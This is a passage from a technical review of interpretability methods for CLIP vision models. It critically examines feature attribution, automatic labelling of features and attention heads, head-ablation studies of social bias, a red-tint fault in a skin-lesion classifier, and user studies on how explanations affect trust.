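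The results were different for insertion, where the Logit Lens had a much larger area than integrated gradients, and activation times Logit Lens reached only 24.01. This is probably because cosine similarity ignores vector length, so when only one or two features are present, the score depends on how well they point towards the text, not on how strongly they are active. Insertion therefore partly measures which features resemble the class name on their own, rather than which features the full image's score depends on.

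Averaged scores depend heavily on which images are averaged. When Dreyer and colleagues used 500 random images instead of images from the class, every method that relies on such an average performed much worse, and the Logit Lens did best. A statement such as "this feature is important for CLIP" therefore needs to specify the images and the text.

These tests measure whether the scores predict the effect of removing features. They don't use the labels, so replacing every label with a random word would not change the results. The setting also favours the approximation, because only a normalisation and a projection come after the layer the autoencoder was trained on. The approximation may work less well at earlier layers. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attribution on sparse features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small,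 where several more layers follow. Attribution methods agreed with each other (rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of intervening on the features. Two attribution methods that pick out the same feature are therefore not independent evidence that it mattered.

Attribution can also show where in the image a feature mattered. In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, Sula (2026) combined feature activations with gradients for each patch and used the result to correct heatmaps of the relevant regions. This made the heatmaps more faithful on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, in tests that included a CLIP model.

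### Relevant features without a matching label

Dreyer and colleagues combine attribution with labels to search for features that matter but don't correspond to anything the user expects. The user supplies a list of expected texts, such as class names. Each feature has an alignment score $s_j(t)$, which measures how well a text fits its top images. The rule flags feature $j$ if its relevance is high and its alignment is low for every expected text:

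$$R_j(I,t)\ge\tau_{\text{rel}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{t'}\,s_j(t')\le\tau_{\text{align}}$$

The user chooses the two thresholds $\tau$. For a general search of ViT-L/14, not tied to a particular prediction, Dreyer and colleagues used activation instead of relevance. They kept features whose average activation on their top 20 images exceeded 3.0 and compared them with the class names of ImageNet-21k.

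A large share of these features matched the class names poorly. Besides the clip art, game graphics, watermarks and car logos already mentioned, the catalogue contains features for captions printed on images, US states, brands of electronics, the letter O or digit 0, and pairs of objects that look alike.

The catalogue shows what CLIP can represent, but not that any of these features affected an answer. High activation is an imperfect sign of relevance, since some strongly active features in the deletion test were unhelpful. Selecting features by activation also favours those that are easy to interpret, because activation had a correlation of 0.75 with the visual similarity of a feature's top images. A feature with confusing top images could matter just as much and be missing from the list.

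### Features that contribute more than usual

The second rule looks for features that contribute unusually much to one text's score. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues measured the feature's relevance on about 200 training images that belong to the class, and calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_j$. For a new image, they then calculated

$$z=\frac{R_j(I,t)-\mu_j}{\hat{\sigma}_j}$$

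They applied this to ViT-B/16, using images from outside the class whose similarity to the class name was no more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the class's own images. A feature became a candidate if $z$ exceeded 3 and the feature was active on at least ten of these images. A person then reviewed the candidates.

Most features are inactive on most images, so a threshold of three standard deviations is less strict than it would be for a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose a feature adds 0.02 to the similarity on two of the 200 class images and nothing on the others. Its mean is 0.0002 and its standard deviation is about 0.002, so the threshold is about 0.006. The rule could then flag the feature on a new image for adding less than a third of what it added on those two ordinary class images. Dreyer and colleagues say that the rule needs roughly normal scores or a large enough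 sample, but a larger sample makes only the average more normal, not the individual scores. Human review is therefore an essential part of the method.

### What the outlier rule found

The search produced 232 failure cases, which Dreyer and colleagues sorted into four kinds. They then tested how well each class name separates real members of the class from the misleading images in several CLIP models, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a random real member scores higher than a random misleading image. The test also included 50 ImageNet artifacts known from earlier work. The table shows how the AUC changed when they put the class name into prompt templates such as "an image of a …", used ImageNet's full class name instead of only the part before the first comma, or did both.

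| Kind of failure | Cases | Templates | Full name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

"Crane" is an example of the first kind. If the class is the bird, its images establish how much each feature normally contributes to the similarity with "crane", and a feature for construction machinery contributes almost nothing. A photograph of a building site is not in the class, but it has a high similarity to the text because the word also means the machine. The machinery feature provides much of that similarity, far more than on pictures of birds, so the rule flags it. The feature's label may be right, and CLIP may have recognised the machine correctly. A longer name helps so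 much because the fault is in the single word, which doesn't specify which crane is meant.

The ImageNet class "Egyptian cat" is a compound noun that names a kind of cat, but CLIP can match its two words separately. A picture of something Egyptian with no cat in it, such as a temple carving, could therefore be quite similar to the text. A feature for ancient Egypt would contribute little on pictures of real Egyptian cats, so its large contribution on the temple carving would stand out. The longer class name helps less here than with "crane", perhaps because it still contains the misleading word.

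These two kinds make up two thirds of the cases, so in most cases the surprising feature reveals an ambiguity in the prompt more than unusual behavior in the image encoder. But better prompts had no measurable effect on spurious correlations.

Larger models were better at separating class members from both the misleading images and ordinary images of other classes, but all four problems occurred in every model tested. The comparison slightly disadvantages ViT-B/16, because Dreyer and colleagues chose most of the misleading images on the grounds that they had fooled that model. The models also differ in training data, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

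### Unexpected reliance, missing word or wrong label?

A feature with high relevance and low alignment could mean three things. The model may rely on something the user didn't expect. The feature may respond to something ordinary that the list has no word for. Or the list may contain the right word, but the labelling method didn't score it highly. The rule can't distinguish between these explanations, and the first can occur together with either of the others.

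The first step is to find a better description without using a list of candidate labels. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) force a single sparse feature in the image encoder to be active while the input is an empty image, then prompt the attached language model to describe what it "sees". The answer is free text, so it can name a watermark even if no candidate list includes one. The description is still only a hypothesis, because it reflects the feature's effect on the language model, which may differ from what activates the feature in photographs.

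*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) proposes a method that performs attribution before labelling. It finds the neurons that contributed to a classifier's prediction, emphasises what they encode, and then uses CLIP to find a matching text. This should reduce descriptions of things that are visible but irrelevant to the prediction. The method still retrieves its texts from a collection, so it can fail when the collection lacks the right word.

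Testing with edited images can separate the explanations if both the feature's activation and the model's answer are recorded. In an invented example, a feature contributes strongly when CLIP classifies a photograph as "lakeside". The feature's best label is "envelope", but the alignment score is very low, and steering suggests "watermark". The last column gives the margin of "lakeside" over the best other class.

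| Version of the photograph | Activation | Margin for "lakeside" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a watermark | 6 | 0.030 |
| Watermark removed | 0 | 0.010 |
| Watermark removed, envelope added | 0 | 0.010 |
| Original, with the feature set to zero | 0 | 0.012 |

The activation follows the watermark and not the envelope, so the label "envelope" is wrong. The labelling method failed only if "watermark" was among the candidates. Otherwise, the vocabulary has a gap. Removing the watermark lowers the margin by 0.020, and setting the feature to zero in the original image lowers it by almost the same amount, so CLIP relies on the watermark, mainly through this feature.

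If the margin had stayed at 0.030 without the watermark, we would have no evidence that this prediction relies on the watermark, even if the feature is surprising. If the activation had followed the envelope, the original label would have been right and its low alignment score would have been misleading. A real test should use many photographs and repeat the last row with other features of similar activation as controls.

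When editing is impractical, covering part of the image can show what a prediction relies on. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi group an image's patches into clusters, mask one cluster at a time and measure the change in CLIP's prediction. This shows whether the prediction depends on the background, for example, but not which component carries the information. Masking also doesn't work for properties that have no specific location, such as the red tint that Dreyer and colleagues found in skin photographs.

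### Removing ten named concepts

Instead of naming features after finding them, one can start with the names. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, present EZPC, which explains a classification as a sum over thousands of named concepts. For ImageNet, the list has 4,751 phrases that GPT-3 wrote from the class names, such as "a short beak". Each concept has a direction $A_j$, which starts out as CLIP's text vector for the phrase. Training then adjusts the directions so that the following score reproduces CLIP's similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from the original text vectors:

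$$f(I,t)=\sum_{j}\langle A_j,\mathbf{z}\rangle\,\langle A_j,t\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ and $t$ have length one. Each term is one concept's contribution, which is large when both the image and the class name match the concept.

To test whether the concepts affect CLIP's predictions, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten that contributed most to each prediction. On 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, this changed the predicted class in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten random concepts. They conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts to make its decisions.

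The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. Removing a concept subtracts its term from the sum that gives the score, so removing the ten largest terms must lower the score at least as much as removing any other ten. The experiment also changes only EZPC's predictions, since nothing inside CLIP changes. EZPC and CLIP gave the same answer for 92.92% of images in this dataset, but they could have calculated those answers differently.

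Random concepts are also an easy comparison, because most of the 4,751 phrases have little to do with any given image. Dreyer and colleagues' random ranking is a harder comparison, because it contains only features that are active on the image. The 16.9% figure also means that the prediction stayed the same in 83.1% of cases without the ten concepts that a user would see as the explanation.

The experiment may measure influence, but it doesn't test whether the names are correct. Shuffling the 4,751 names among the directions would make the explanations nonsensical but leave both percentages unchanged.

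Other results from the same work give mixed evidence about the names. After training, the cosine between a direction and the text vector of its own name averaged 0.65. The text vectors of different names had an average cosine of 0.69 with each other, so 0.65 does not indicate a close match. This doesn't prove that the names are wrong, because CLIP's text vectors are all similar to each other, and the trained directions may be even further from other names. Checking how often a direction's own name is the closest of all 4,751 names would settle this.

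Weakening the penalty made EZPC slightly more accurate but brought unrelated concepts into its explanations, so accurate predictions don't guarantee good names. Even with the normal penalty, the top concepts for the cardinal, a red songbird, include both "a red crest on the head" and "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs).

One test would give a different result if the names were shuffled. On photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" was on the bird in 96.7% of images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This is some evidence that the first name fits, but the test covers only two hand-picked concepts and one species. A direction that responded to birds of any colour would also have passed.

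## How a wrong label produces misplaced trust or blame

A wrong label does the most harm when someone acts on it, for example by approving a model or removing one of its components. It can lead people to trust a model because they wrongly believe it lacks a certain fault, or to blame a component for a fault it doesn't cause.

A harmless-sounding label can lead reviewers to trust a component that responds to a spurious cue. Suppose a feature in a skin-cancer classifier responds to rulers, which doctors photograph more often beside suspicious moles. If the feature is labeled "skin texture", a reviewer has no reason to look at it again. Reviewers can also trust a model too much after a repair. Removing the "location" heads improved CLIP's results on Waterbirds, but the background still influenced many answers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had stopped using location.

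A suspicious label can lead people to blame a harmless component. The "fishing" neurons in the satellite-image classifier are an example, since the classifier's accuracy didn't depend on them. People can also blame a real fault on the wrong component. Removing that component takes something useful from the model and leaves the fault in place, and people may then trust the model more than before because they think they have fixed it.

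### A hypothetical audit

In this invented example, a model has 1,000 components, and 20 of them carry spurious cues. The labelling method gives 18 of the 20 a label that reveals the cue, and gives the other two harmless labels. It also gives suspicious labels to 2% of the remaining 980 components, which is about 20. An auditor who flags every suspicious label therefore flags about 38 components, more than half of them wrongly, and misses the two faulty components with harmless labels.

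The labelling method sounds accurate, since it is right about 90% of the faulty components and 98% of the harmless ones. The flags are unreliable because faults are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of components with a fault, $s$ the share of faulty components that the method flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.02}\approx0.48$$

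With only 5 faulty components in 1,000, the same method would be right about just 18% of its flags.

A second test can help. For example, the auditor can edit the suspected cue out of some images and check whether the model's answers change. Suppose this test detects 90% of faulty components, wrongly implicates 5% of harmless ones, and makes its errors independently of the labels. The auditor can flag components that fail both tests or components that fail at least one. The table shows the expected numbers.

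| Rule for flagging | Faulty components flagged | Harmless components flagged | Share of flags that are right | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious label | 18.0 | 19.6 | 48% | 2.0 |
| Suspicious label and failed second test | 16.2 | 1.0 | 94% | 3.8 |
| Suspicious label or failed second test | 19.8 | 67.6 | 23% | 0.2 |

Requiring both a suspicious label and a positive result on the second test nearly eliminates misplaced blame but almost doubles the number of missed faults. Accepting either one finds nearly every fault but blames many more harmless components. It also takes far more work, because the auditor has to run the second test on the 962 components without a suspicious label instead of on the 38 with one.

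The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If the same CLIP model wrote the labels and judged the edited images, half of the wrongly flagged components might also fail the second test. Then only 62% of the flags would be right under the strict rule, instead of 94%.

### Do heads with consistent labels cause social bias?

Madasu and colleagues claim that heads with a high Concept Consistency Score (CCS) are the main contributors to social bias in CLIP. They had six models rank photographs of people by their similarity to neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist". They then removed all the heads with a CCS of 5 and repeated the test.

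Their measure of bias, MaxSkew, is usually calculated as

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K=\max_g\,\ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the $K$ highest-ranked images and $q_g$ is the share it would have without bias. A value of zero means that no group is over-represented. The published values seem to be in hundredths, in which case a racial skew of 64.61 means that the most over-represented group typically has about 1.9 times its expected share.

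The table shows the results on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, with $K=900$.

| Model and training data | Race, before → after | Change | Gender, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 61.75 → 60.47 | −1.28 | 41.24 → 41.11 | −0.13 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 49.20 → 48.32 | −0.88 | 21.35 → 20.97 | −0.38 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 64.61 → 55.55 | −9.06 | 40.19 → 38.21 | −1.98 |
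| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 59.21 → 56.72 | −2.49 | 43.55 → 43.11 | −0.44 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 59.28 → 59.75 | +0.47 | 34.70 → 32.23 | −2.47 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 61.92 → 55.59 | −6.33 | 43.02 → 39.17 | −3.85 |

The skew fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though by less than one point in four of them. Madasu and colleagues write that it fell for both race and gender in all models, but their table shows a small rise in racial skew for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

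They also tested OpenAI's models on SocialCounterfactuals, a set of images of people in various occupations. Gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in ViT-B/32 and from 2.42 to 1.62 in ViT-L/14, but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in ViT-B/16. Racial skew fell from 3.65 to 2.43 in ViT-B/32 and from 2.43 to 0.81 in ViT-L/14.

These changes, though large in relative terms, may come from very few cases. For gender, the measure uses only the top four images. If three of the four show the same gender, the skew is $\ln(0.75/0.5)\approx0.405$. All the gender values above are within about 0.01 of a whole multiple of 0.405. The rise in ViT-B/16 could therefore be from two skewed cases to five, and the fall in ViT-B/32 from ten to three.

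The more serious problem is that the bias tables, unlike the accuracy tests, have no column for random heads. Removing other heads might reduce the skew just as much.

General damage could reduce the skew too. A model that is worse at matching photographs to occupations ranks people more randomly, and a random ranking favours no group. The FairFace results for race fit this explanation. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had the largest fall in racial skew and also the largest loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A, from 49.85% to 25.49%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the loss on ImageNet-A and the fall in skew is 0.89 for race but only 0.26 for gender. Damage therefore probably doesn't explain everything, though six models are too few to be sure.

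Even with a control, the experiment couldn't show which heads are responsible for the skew, because it removes up to 21 heads at once. Most of those heads have labels that name things like locations, objects and colours. Removing the high-scoring heads usually went together with lower skew, but the results don't establish that these heads contribute more to bias than others do, or that a consistent label is a warning sign. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in November 2025, Madasu and colleagues still write that they "prove" the link.

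### A biased head with the label "People"

A later study by Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, includes the missing control. They used the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 to classify 25,416 photographs from the FACET benchmark into 42 occupations. The model misclassified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

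To find the heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over the images of an occupation and compared the result with text vectors for that occupation and for gender. They then replaced the direct effects of four selected heads with averages. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predictions don't depend on gender and 1 if the dependence is as strong as possible. The overall V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the average V over ten draws stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

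This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the selected heads had an advantage. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and chose the one that gave the lowest bias on the same images, but they did no such search for the random heads. They acknowledge the risk of circularity. It is also unclear how they calculated the overall value of 0.381, which is too high to be the average over the 19 occupations with significant gender differences.

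The results for doctors are easier to interpret:

| Heads removed | Cramér's V | Women called doctors | Women called nurses | Men called doctors | Men called nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Head 4 in layer 23 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Head 4 in layer 23 accounts for most of the improvement. Madasu and colleagues, apparently studying the same model, labeled this head "People" and gave it a perfect CCS. The label isn't wrong, but it doesn't show that the head helps make the model mistake female doctors for nurses. When Yasser and colleagues added texts about gender, age and occupation to TEXTSPAN's candidate pool, the head's texts included "A photo of a woman" and the new text for "male". An auditor who relied on the original label, "People", could easily have trusted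 the head.

Trusting the model after the repair would also be a mistake. With all four heads removed, it still misclassified 55.3% of female doctors as nurses, 18.6 points above the rate for male doctors. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the same cue had helped the model recognise them.

It would also be wrong to blame head 4 for all demographic bias. The method selected it as one of three heads for age bias, but removing all three barely changed the overall measure, from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age difference was for guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. Removing head 4 alone made this bias slightly worse. There were only 29 older guards, so small changes mean little, but the results give no reason to remove the head to fix age bias.

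### The skin-lesion classifier

Dreyer and colleagues used labels to help find and reduce a fault. They trained a linear classifier to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions, using image representations from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. They then used a sparse autoencoder and attribution scores to find the features that most influenced the answer "non-melanoma".

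Two of these features were labelled "shades of red" and "shades of pink", and contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output on average. Dreyer and colleagues interpreted them as responding to a reddish background. To check whether the classifier relied on redness, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The extra red had pushed the answers towards "non-melanoma", as expected from the attribution scores. Such a classifier could miss a melanoma because the surrounding skin is red.

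To correct this, Dreyer and colleagues compared non-melanoma images that activated the red feature strongly with ones that activated it weakly. The difference between the two groups' average representations gave a direction $u_{\text{red}}$. They then trained a new classifier on altered representations:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u_{\text{red}}$$

Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change (0.5 in the main experiment). The random shifts made redness a less reliable cue during training. When the researchers reddened the test images again, the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

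The label still leaves out where the red is. After the correction, the red feature counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds to the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red. But their edit reddened the whole image, so it can't distinguish a response to the lesion from a response to the skin around it. Changing the colour of only the lesion or only the surrounding skin could distinguish them. Until someone does this, it would be premature to blame the feature for everything it contributes, or to trust the corrected classifier's use of it.

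### How people respond to wrong explanations

The user studies closest to this question tested other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted image regions and similar examples. They show how people react to explanations of a model's answers, but not how an engineer would act on a wrong label for an attention head.

People don't reliably lose trust when an explanation is bad. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed the age of people in photographs with the help of a model's prediction. Some saw sensible explanations of the prediction, while others saw spurious or random ones. On average, participants rated the sensible explanations 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Most participants called the explanations reasonable, even when the explanations obviously didn't focus on faces.

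The study measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the model's prediction. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust, even when the prediction was inaccurate. But the estimate was uncertain enough that random explanations could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction than no explanation did, so the result doesn't prove that faulty explanations leave trust unchanged.

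Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports an experiment in which 165 people judged classifiers of handwritten digits. Misclassifications seemed more correct to participants who saw example-based explanations. The explanations had little effect on overall trust, which depended more on the error rate. Trust was much lower for classifiers with 30% errors than for those with 3%.

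*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) similarly found that participants' confidence in the model's wrong answers tended to rise with the amount of explanation they saw. When the model was right, they were fairly confident in its answer with or without an explanation. Attributes are probably the closest thing in these studies to a text label, and misplaced trust can lead to a confident wrong diagnosis.

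There is less evidence about misplaced blame. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding explanations to a text classifier lowered people's trust in its most accurate version, whether the explanations reflected the classifier's reasoning or were random. Explanations made no difference for the least accurate version, which people already distrusted. A strange but accurate explanation can apparently make people doubt a system that works well, although this may not hold for image models.

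Two other studies are more favourable to explanations. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) asked people whether a model had learned a simple rule about the corners of small images. Without explanations, 35% believed it had, and 65% did when the highlighted pixels came to match the rule. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), people predicted how well a system would answer questions about images. On questions the system got wrong, those who relied more on the explanations made better predictions. This is a correlation, so the explanations may have helped, or more careful participants may have paid more attention to them.

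A direct test of component labels would start with a model that has a known fault. Some participants would see correct labels, some would see plausible wrong ones, and the rest would see none. Each would then decide which component to remove and whether to approve the model. Researchers could count how often participants blamed the wrong component and how often they trusted the faulty model.

### Labels as a source of hypotheses

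An imperfect label can still save a lot of work if people treat it as a reason to run a test. In the hypothetical audit, only 2% of all components are faulty, but 48% of the flagged ones are. Finding 18 of the 20 faults by testing components at random would take about 900 tests on average, even if the test were always accurate. With the labels, it would take 38. If a component is wrongly labeled suspicious, testing it leads to one unnecessary test, whereas acting on the label without testing could damage the model.

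A label can be useful by leading to a prediction that could fail. Ji and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an ImageNet classifier that responds mainly to cats' eyes. If that description is right, removing the neuron should reduce accuracy more for cats than for other classes, and the loss was mostly in categories of cats and their relatives. They also warn that labels for redundant neurons, which don't contribute to decisions, can mislead people about why the model gave an answer.

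Labels are much less helpful for finding the two faults that the audit missed, because the labels of the faulty components don't suggest a problem. An auditor who tested 100 of the 962 unflagged components at random would have only about a 20% chance of including at least one of the two. A better approach is to start with the components that have the highest attribution scores on the model's wrong answers, even if their labels look harmless.
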